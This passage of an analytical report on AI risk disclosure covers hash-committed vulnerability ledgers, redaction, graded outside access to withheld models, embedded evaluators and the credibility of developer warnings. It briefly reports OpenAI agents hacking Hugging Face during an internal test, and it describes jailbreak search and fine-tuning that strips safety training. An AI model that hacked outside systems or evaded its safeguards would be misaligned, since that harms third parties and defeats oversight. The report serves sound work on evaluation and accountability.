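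An ordinary reader can therefore examine the reasoning but has to trust the detection rates, while a biosecurity researcher can request the data and check the rates. Scientists in the bird flu dispute didn't have this option. The weakness that the study disclosed was also unusually easy to reduce before publication, because a few software developers could fix much of it. An AI developer whose finding can't be fixed this way could still copy the system for granting access to the data.

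### Committing to a hidden document

A developer that cannot publish its evidence yet can still make it possible to prove later that the evidence existed. It does this with a cryptographic commitment, a published code that fixes a hidden document's content. In the hospital example, the company would take these steps:

1. It writes a full report on one flaw, including where the flaw is and how to reproduce it.
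2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash.
3. It publishes the hash and sends the report privately to the software's maker.
4. Once hospitals have had time to install the repair, it publishes the report.
5. Anyone can run the published file through the same function. If the result matches the earlier hash, the file has not changed.

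The method works because changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash or to recover the file from its hash. But an attacker may be able to guess a short document. If the company hashed only the name of the faulty product, an attacker could hash the name of every product on the market until one matched. A detailed report is too hard to guess, and a company can protect a short one by adding a long string of random characters before hashing it.

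Anthropic hashes the hidden file with SHA-3-512, a standard hash function. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) specifies the file's exact format, down to the order of the fields and the absence of spaces between them, because any difference would change the hash. The file includes the affected project, the flaw's location, a description, the steps for reproducing the flaw, and any severity ratings from Claude and an outside security firm that existed when Anthropic computed the hash. It contains only a second hash in place of the working demonstration of an attack, so Anthropic can reveal the report and let readers verify it without giving them the demonstration.

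### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic announced its defensive programme on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which described some flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others, the company provided hashes and promised to reveal the specifics after a fix. On 22 May it launched a public dashboard with a ledger of such hashes. The dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects, according to Coopersmith's post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026).

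Each ledger entry starts as a hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, the entry also shows its status, severity ratings and discovery date. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes, along with a link to a page where readers can download and check the hidden file. For flaws reported before 1 January 2027, the deadline is 90 days. For flaws reported later, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, or sooner if a patch arrives. The policy allows extensions, and Anthropic normally withholds the full technical details for another 30 days after a patch.

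Two outside counts show how far the entries had progressed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the ledger in late August for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. The second count, for November, comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Status on the ledger | Late August 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
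| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Disclosed | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Pre-disclosure | 191 | About 189, by subtraction |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| All entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |

"Disclosed" here means that Anthropic has told the maintainer, so most of these flaws are still not public. The November categories overlap, since they add up to more than 7,349. The 5,087 most likely include the 217 fixed entries, because 5,087 is also the dashboard's total of reported flaws. If so, 4,870 entries were reported but not marked fixed, and Anthropic had yet to report about 189.

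The fixed entries, about 3% of the ledger, are the best available guide to how many entries Anthropic had revealed. For nearly all the rest, readers had a hash but nothing to compare it to. Anthropic's count of patched flaws was much higher, at 629. The delay between patching and publication may explain some of the difference. Garrity had found a similar gap in August, with 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 on the ledger, and suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the data carefully.

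Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was withholding details and telling people to "trust us". The ledger only partly addresses this complaint. Critics can use it to catch Anthropic if the company later alters a report, but for now they have to take the contents of most reports on trust.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the document existed, in exactly its published form, no later than the day the hash became public. It does not confirm the ledger's "date committed", which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. By late August the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so outsiders could not rely on its dates to establish when most of the documents were written. Anthropic could solve this by sending each hash to an independent timestamping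 service on the day it computes the hash.

A hash also doesn't show that a finding is true, since a company can hash a mistaken report as easily as a correct one. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, and it warns on its dashboard that these may include false positives. Severity is just as uncertain. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The hash preserves Claude's original rating, so readers can make this comparison, but it doesn't show whose rating is better.

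The revealed reports may also be unrepresentative. A dishonest company could commit to a hundred contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's ledger makes this easier to detect because hashes stay on it permanently, including those of withdrawn and duplicate entries, so anyone can count the ones left unexplained. However, an entry withdrawn before its reveal shows only the hash and date, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic withdrew it because it was wrong or because a small edit had created a new hash. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, out of 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the most severe. The proportion of severe flaws on the ledger is therefore a poor guide to the proportion among everything the models found.

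Permanent entries help outsiders notice corrections. In November, Anthropic lowered its totals of reported and acknowledged flaws after finding that many were duplicates. It marked the duplicates on the ledger and explained the change. Without the marked entries, readers would have seen only that the totals had fallen.

Finally, the mathematics does not force a company to reveal the document. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. The ledger had not changed since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. It also omitted a flaw that Anthropic had publicly identified in April, though the dashboard listed that flaw by November. A commitment proves almost nothing until the company reveals the document, so its value depends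 on the company keeping to a schedule that outsiders can monitor.

A developer could use the same technique for a whole risk analysis by publishing a hash of the full report on the day it releases a model. An investigator who later obtained the report could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it after something went wrong. Choosing when to reveal the report is difficult because it might contain a method for making a biological weapon, which could remain dangerous for decades. For such a report, the developer should name an independent body that can read it and a date for reconsidering whether to make it public.

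### Redacting a report

In most risk analyses, only some passages would help an attacker, so a developer can remove those and publish the rest. How much readers can still learn depends on how the developer removes them.

A company that removes dangerous details from a published risk analysis should mark each gap where it occurs. If it deletes two pages on jailbreaks without marking the gap, readers may assume that it never tested any. A note such as "two pages removed: successful jailbreaks and their wording" shows that the company ran the tests and that some jailbreaks worked. The company can usually leave in the number of attempts and the success rate. In the rare case where even the subject of a passage is dangerous to reveal, it can mark the gap without describing what was there.

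Each cut also needs its own reason. If the company says only that it removed material "for security", readers can't tell whether a cut protects hospitals or only the company. The company can test each cut by asking what an attacker could do with the passage that they could not do without it. If the answer is nothing, the company needs another reason for the cut and should state it.

The company should name the outside reviewers who read the full text and say what they concluded. For example, it could report that two named specialists in hospital security read all the deleted pages, that the company paid them, and that one of them thought the estimate of the remaining risk was too low. Readers could then consider whether the reviewers were competent and free to disagree, which is hard to do if the company says only that "independent experts reviewed this report."

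A hash makes this review more reliable. If the company publishes the hash of the complete report alongside the redacted version, the reviewers, and a regulator who asks for the report a year later, can confirm that they were given the same document. The company can also hash each section separately, adding random characters to the short ones. It can then reveal the section on a flaw as soon as hospitals have repaired the flaw, and keep the others private.

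## Letting outsiders test a withheld model

Outside reviewers who read a company's full risk report still see only the tests the company ran. They can learn more by testing the model themselves. Under controlled access, the company lets chosen or vetted people use the model on certain conditions. Those conditions determine which of the company's claims a tester can check.

### Use without a copy

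People can use a model without having a copy of its file. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers keep the file and let others use the model only in certain ways.

Letting outsiders test a withheld model requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use the model, for what purpose, and which requests it will answer. They include software, such as filters, and procedures, such as checking each applicant. OpenAI, for example, limited GPT-Rosalind to vetted users. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy.

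Developers can't get the same result by publishing a model with a piece missing. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane pointed out that users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot.

### Five grades of access

The table applies five grades of access to the model that finds flaws in hospital record software.

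| Grade of access | What testers can do | What they can find out | What they still cannot tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Watch the company use the model | Whether it can find a flaw at least once | How often it succeeds, and on which other programs |
| Interface with safeguards on | Send their own requests to the version customers get | What an ordinary user gets, and how easily a jailbreak works | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
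| Interface with safeguards off | Send requests without filters or trained refusals | How much the model would help a gang that had bypassed the safeguards | Abilities that their requests failed to draw out |
| Permission to retrain | Train the model further on their own data | What a gang could do with stolen weights | What happens inside the model as it works |
| Weights on a secure site | Examine and alter the model's internal calculations | Whether there are signs of abilities or weaknesses that requests did not reveal | Which gangs would attack, and what else they would need |

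A demonstration is more convincing if the audience picks the task. If health officials name a program in the morning and the model finds a flaw in it by noon, they can rule out rehearsal. They still cannot estimate how often the model succeeds from one attempt.

Testers need the interface both with and without safeguards to estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the organisations testing GPT-5's cyber and biological capabilities used the model both ways. The UK AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, with its cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking requests) switched off.

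Researchers often use coarser labels. With "black-box" access, testers see only what goes into a model and what comes out. With "white-box" access, they can also examine and change its internal workings, and "grey-box" access falls in between. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts an interface as black-box whether the safeguards are on or off. A company that reports only "black-box testing" therefore doesn't disclose whether the safeguards were on, which is the detail that matters most for judging misuse risk.

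### Testing Claude Fable 5 through its filters

Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic withheld from the public. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's filters checked whether each request involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the software recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who used the API got a refusal, and could either send the request on to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

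The choice of how to count refusals had a large effect on some scores. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second highest, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score. That score therefore reflects both models' answers, while the lower one partly measures how often the filters were triggered. Neither shows how well Fable 5 would have done on the questions it refused.

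Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, tried to separate the two models. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and passed 22.8% of those it completed alone. That pass rate is a fairer measure of Fable 5, but it leaves out the tasks that set off the filters, whose subjects a misuse assessment would most need to cover.

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to do a verified run because Anthropic required every user to let it keep requests and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. It offered to post results if it could test the model without doing so. Keeping records helps a developer detect misuse, but an outside tester's questions lose their value if they reach the people who train the models. In its GPT-5 testing, OpenAI had agreed to retain no data where testers needed that.

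The tests produced some evidence about the safeguard filters. Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, but these were ordinary test questions, not jailbreaks.

### Whether an interface is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders who can only send requests to a model will miss too much. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and finding no failures does not prove there are none. A developer that knows the test questions could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

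Testers with access to a model's internal calculations can search for jailbreaks more efficiently. They can compute which changes to a request would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of trying one wording after another. Some of the resulting jailbreaks look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

Letting outsiders retrain a model helps them test what it could do without its refusals. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples removed nearly all of a language model's safety training. If the hospital company plans to publish its weights, or fears that someone will steal them, testing the model with its refusals intact reveals little about what others could do with it.

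Examining a model's internal workings can also provide some evidence that it lacks a tendency. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Testers with only an interface could look for flattery in the answers, but with internal access they could check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it does not, the chatbot cannot easily be adjusting its answers to users' politics. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect and still developing.

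*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI audits, treats black-box access through an interface as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in use. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and testers can apply the same method to models built in different ways.

Both positions accept that some audits need more than an interface, so they are closer than they look. For misuse, the right grade of access depends mainly on how attackers could reach the model. If the hospital company keeps its weights secure, a gang has to use the interface, so a long test with and without safeguards covers most of what the gang could try. If the weights might get out, testers also need to retrain the model. Internal access is most useful when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous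 ability, because that claim is the hardest to check by asking the model questions.

More recently, Charnock and colleagues have graded three things separately: access to the model, information about it, and time. Testers who know how the company ran its own evaluations can look for what it missed, and those who know how the filters work can target their weak points. The three grades combine into levels that run from an interface with minimal information to full internal access with comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for large jumps in capability, or when the release decision depends on the result.

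Access has lagged behind these proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that it still depends on the developer's discretion, and that many independent organisations work through public interfaces or in short windows that have rarely opened more than a few weeks before launch. It names the American and British government institutes, and pilots by the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research, as examples of deeper access.

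### Time, publication, money and legal protection

Testers with extensive access can still learn little if the other terms are poor. A company that chooses its own testers can pick friendly or inexperienced ones. It needs some say to keep out people who might steal the model, but it could limit itself to rejecting candidates on stated grounds such as security. Shevlane suggested that developers could also hand decisions about access to someone else, or that governments could regulate those decisions.

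Outside testers often have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer testing can delay a release, and the company may change the model in the meantime, making the final version different from the one tested.

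A computing budget matters for a similar reason. Running 1,000 trial attacks on hospital software instead of 100 would take ten times as much computing, but thirty successes would put the true rate between about 2% and 4.3%, a much narrower range than three successes in 100 gave.

The right to publish is especially important for a withheld model. OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with testers, which required written approval for any publication and classed the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential. A tester who found something alarming in a model that OpenAI never released would therefore need the company's permission to tell anyone. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers published reports under these terms, but readers could not know whether it had rejected others.

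Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before testers publish them. This resembles coordinated disclosure and is reasonable if the contract sets a deadline.

Testers have a conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them, but testing is expensive and someone has to fund it. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. A tester that hopes for another contract may still judge the company leniently. Donations are one alternative. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though few evaluators are likely to match that.

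Testers also need legal protection. A researcher who looks for jailbreaks without an invitation may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close her account or sue. The company can remove this threat by promising not to act against good-faith research, a protection Longpre and colleagues argued for in 2025.

Employees who talk to testers may need protection too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would mean testers learn less from them, whatever the reason for the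 dismissals.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. One argument for this arrangement is that testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, the model-distribution company, during an internal test in July. The hack happened well before the stage at which outsiders usually see a model.

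Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator, and then announced on 15 October that it had given access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators will see safety information that the company cannot make public, and will publish their evidence and conclusions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares three of the arrangements. The information on METR comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the information on Apollo from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and the information on Transluce from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with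 OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data or legal advice, and normally no model architecture | Selected models, including unfinished versions, with training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
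| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow, agreed categories | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| If the two sides disagree about cuts | METR can object publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if the cuts affected its conclusions |

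METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what Amodei promised, but the terms OpenAI gives its assessors do not match Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR's report, republished as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

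Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on so much of what its assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. The criticism is fair, but Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This will give readers some idea of what Transluce could not check, which companies' own reports often leave out. Transluce is taking no payment and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

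Goodfire instead studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than assessment.

These programmes may also reduce misuse risk less than their publicity suggests. OpenAI's first assessments concern whether models act against their developer's wishes and whether its safeguards would catch them, but do not directly measure how much a model would help a criminal. At Anthropic, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluator. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators in that tier do narrow reviews and, unlike those in the middle tier, need Anthropic's permission to publish. A specialist best placed to check a warning about biological weapons could therefore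 have less freedom to report on it than a generalist. Some of SecureBio's findings may be too dangerous to publish, but Anthropic could remove specific passages, as it does with METR.

### Leaks, customers and excluded defenders

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location with help from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to The Next Web, the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

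Nobody reported that the group had used the model for cyberattacks. But the group had been using Mythos regularly since the release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic's monitoring had apparently failed to stop it for about two weeks. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

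The breach is a reason to control access more tightly, but only a weak reason to exclude testers. The group got in through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic would have needed contractors even without outside evaluation. The group could use the model but, as far as anyone reported, did not get a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers accounts that expire automatically, limiting each tester to the access they need, and logging what testers do. Casper and colleagues propose that testers with the deepest access work in a secure room at the company. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. They also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a rival, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

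A company's chosen partners may also be its customers. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes Apple and Goldman Sachs, which were among the recipients of Mythos, as enterprise partners. Such firms can use the model to find flaws in their own software, but they are less suited to judging the developer's claims because they may want to keep their access. The problem extends to paid evaluators. Anthropic funds Accenture's assessment directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that those who assess a laboratory should have no other significant business with it.

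The simplest solution is to separate using the model from evaluating it. A bank can use the model to repair its systems, while an organisation with no commercial interest in the developer judges how dangerous the model is. This may leave fewer qualified evaluators, so a developer that uses a business partner as an evaluator should at least disclose the relationship and have another evaluator check the main conclusions.

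Defenders outside a programme have a more serious complaint, because they get no time to prepare. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic limited Mythos to 40 large technology firms to give them a head start on attackers. If the model leaks, a small hospital faces the same attackers without that head start.

A hospital without access to the model still benefits when a partner finds a flaw in software the hospital uses, because the patch is available to everyone. But nobody is checking the programs that the hospital's own staff wrote, or whether its old equipment can take the update. Releasing the model to everyone would help the hospital only if it had staff to use it, and would help attackers immediately. It would be better to give access to those who defend many small organisations at once, such as the makers of hospital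 software and the agencies that support hospitals.

### Access as a check on published analysis

Even if six evaluators get ideal access to a model, most people, including legislators and hospital managers, still have to rely on the evaluators' reports. Testing also cannot provide everything a risk analysis needs. With enough time, testers can estimate success rates, but the developer has to explain its own reasoning about the number of attempts, the harm and the rule for release.

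The two therefore work best together. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's stated safety claims, then report publicly. This requires the developer to write claims precise enough to disprove. If the hospital company says its filters cut a gang's success rate from 3% to 1%, testers can check this by attempting the attacks.

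Outsiders can check an analysis without running the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted version. It assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which its staff retrained to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, so outside experts reviewed the methods and results instead. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

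A developer can also offer much less. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. The statement helps a little, because a false one could embarrass the company later, but METR could not use it to find a mistake in OpenAI's results.

Outside access could replace a published analysis only if independent evaluators saw everything relevant, did the whole analysis themselves and were free to publish it. METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly meets these conditions. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does not, because it forbids publishing results on internal-only models, so the public would learn nothing from it about a model OpenAI withheld.

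## Whether a developer's warning is credible, and who should decide

Most people will never test a withheld model, and many have to respond to a warning before any outside evaluator has reported on the model. They therefore judge the warning partly by which company issued it and what that company stands to gain.

### Sincerity and accuracy

A warning is sincere if the developer believes it and accurate if the danger is real. A developer whose staff overestimate their own model can be sincere but wrong, and one that exaggerates for publicity can turn out to be right. Evidence about motives helps outsiders judge sincerity, but to judge accuracy they need the contents of a risk analysis, such as test results and a comparison with existing means of causing the same harm.

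OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 seem to have been sincere. In 2018, months before the announcement brought any publicity, some staff had argued for holding the model back. But sincere fears can still be inaccurate, and OpenAI later found no strong evidence of misuse. People with no product to promote can be wrong too, like the specialists whose forecasts for the novice biology trial were much too high.

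If a critic shows that a company profits from warning about a danger, outsiders have a reason to want better evidence, but the danger may still be real.

### Motives for overstating a danger

Critics most often suggest that developers issue warnings to get attention. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton thought OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. OpenAI's decision to let journalists use the model early supports the charge. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, took a similar view of Anthropic, repeating a commentator's comparison of its model launches to Apple's iPhone launches, with existential dread as the product. But heavy coverage doesn't show that a company issued a warning to get attention.

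A warning may also attract investment, because a dangerous model is usually a powerful one. OpenAI was a non-profit when it announced GPT-2. A month later, it said it would become a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid that could offer investors a return (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI issued the warning to attract investors, since the staff's concerns went back to the previous year.

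A company might also want a reputation for care, which would fit the partly symbolic purpose of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2. This motive is hard to hold against a company, because a company that really was careful would earn the same reputation.

Finally, a company can sell restricted access, and customers may pay more for a model that their competitors cannot get. Some of the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview were Anthropic's business partners. But a company that sincerely feared that its model was dangerous would also give it to selected defenders first, so the arrangement alone is weak evidence of the motive.

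### Motives for understating it

Developers also have reasons to play down a danger. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, lists several. Researchers and institutions may fear that discussing risks will put off clients or funders, lead a journal to reject or delay their paper, or provoke a public backlash. A company may also discuss minor risks at length to distract from the risks of its main business.

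Regulation could also give a company reason to understate or overstate a danger. A company that saw the US government make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 may hesitate to publicise a weakness in its own models. A large company might overstate a danger if it expected rules that it could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not. That would be risky, because the company cannot be sure what rules officials will write.

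Some omissions that auditors found in model reports from 2025, such as missing comparisons with human experts, made models look less capable. A wish to reassure readers could explain these omissions, but so could carelessness or a tight deadline.

### What withholding costs

The best reply to the charge of hype is that withholding a finished model loses a company sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. A company that was bluffing would be reluctant to make that sacrifice, so withholding a model is better evidence of sincerity than a press release.

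A warning is more credible when the developer loses income by acting on it, and the larger the loss, the stronger the evidence. OpenAI probably gave up little income by withholding GPT-2, because it was still a non-profit and was not selling the model. A company that sells access only to selected customers gives up part of its income, and one that issues a warning but releases the model anyway gives up none. Even a large sacrifice is evidence only that the company believes its warning, because a company that overestimates its model loses the same sales as one that is right.

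### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how motives affect the value of a warning. The belief after a warning is:

(prior × a) ÷ (prior × a + (1 − prior) × b)

The prior is how likely the listener thought the danger was before hearing the warning. The term a is how often the company would warn if the danger were real, and b is how often it would warn if the danger were not real.

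As an illustration, suppose a hospital regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would at least double criminals' success in breaking into record systems. Its developer would warn of this danger 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Among 100 such models, the developer would warn about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 48 of the 80 others. Only 18 of the 66 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the regulator's belief from 20% to about 27%.

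Now suppose the company produces evidence that, like the warning, would appear 90% of the time if the danger were real, but only 10% of the time if it were not. Among 100 models, it would appear for 18 dangerous ones and eight others, so the regulator's belief that the danger is real should rise from 20% to about 69%. The evidence is worth more than the warning because it would rarely appear without a real danger.

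The same calculation shows why a warning from a company with strong reasons to keep quiet deserves more weight.

| What the regulator receives | How often, if the danger is real | How often, if it is not | Belief afterwards, from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warning from a company that issues them readily | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A warning from a company that rarely issues them | 30% | 5% | 60% |
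| Evidence that is hard to produce without a real danger | 90% | 10% | 69% |

If the reluctant company said nothing, the regulator's belief would fall only to about 16%, because that company usually keeps quiet even when the danger is real. Silence from the company that readily issues warnings would lower the regulator's belief to about 6%.

Newport recommends almost entirely discounting AI companies' claims until someone has independently verified them. In Bayesian terms, this would be right if companies were about equally likely to issue a warning whether or not the danger was real. Even then, the regulator's estimate should stay at 20% rather than drop to zero, because discounting a warning means ignoring it, not treating it as evidence of safety.

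A small change in the probability of a danger can also change what people should do about it. Suppose emergency repairs would cost a hospital $500,000, and would prevent a $2 million loss if the danger is real but achieve nothing if it is not. The repairs are worth paying for if the chance of danger is above 25%, so the hospital should hold off at 20% and go ahead at 27%, even though at 27% the danger is still probably not real.

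Nobody knows the real values of a and b for any AI company. Outsiders could estimate them roughly from a company's past warnings, but they would have to know which of those warnings proved correct. Leading developers have also issued too few warnings for a reliable estimate.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Two economists found conditions under which a listener can learn a great deal from what a company leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows how many apples are in a sealed box, while buyers know only that it holds between zero and 100. The seller can keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and return the box.

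If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with one apple would have said so. Every seller with something in the box therefore does best to reveal the exact number. Economists call this process unravelling.

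Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide but not falsify them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Which results are unfavourable to an AI company depends on what it wants people to believe. If the hospital company wants people to believe that its model is dangerous, and could show for free how many flaws experts had confirmed, its silence suggests that they confirmed few or none. If it wants people to believe that the model is safe, its silence about a test for dangerous capabilities suggests that the model did worryingly well.

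The result holds only if outsiders can check what the company discloses, disclosure costs the company almost nothing, and outsiders know that it has the information. A company that has not tested its model has no result to hide, but outsiders may be unable to tell its silence from that of a company with an alarming result. Outsiders also cannot check vague claims. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients cannot verify because "best" is not specific enough. The claim that a model is "too dangerous" is also too vague to verify.

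### When the proof is hazardous

The argument from silence fails when publishing the proof would help attackers, because a responsible company with real proof and a company that was bluffing would both stay silent. Suppose the hospital company has a list of unrepaired flaws and the steps for exploiting them. Publishing it would prove the model's ability but put hospitals at risk, so a responsible company would withhold it. A company that was bluffing would have no list to publish.

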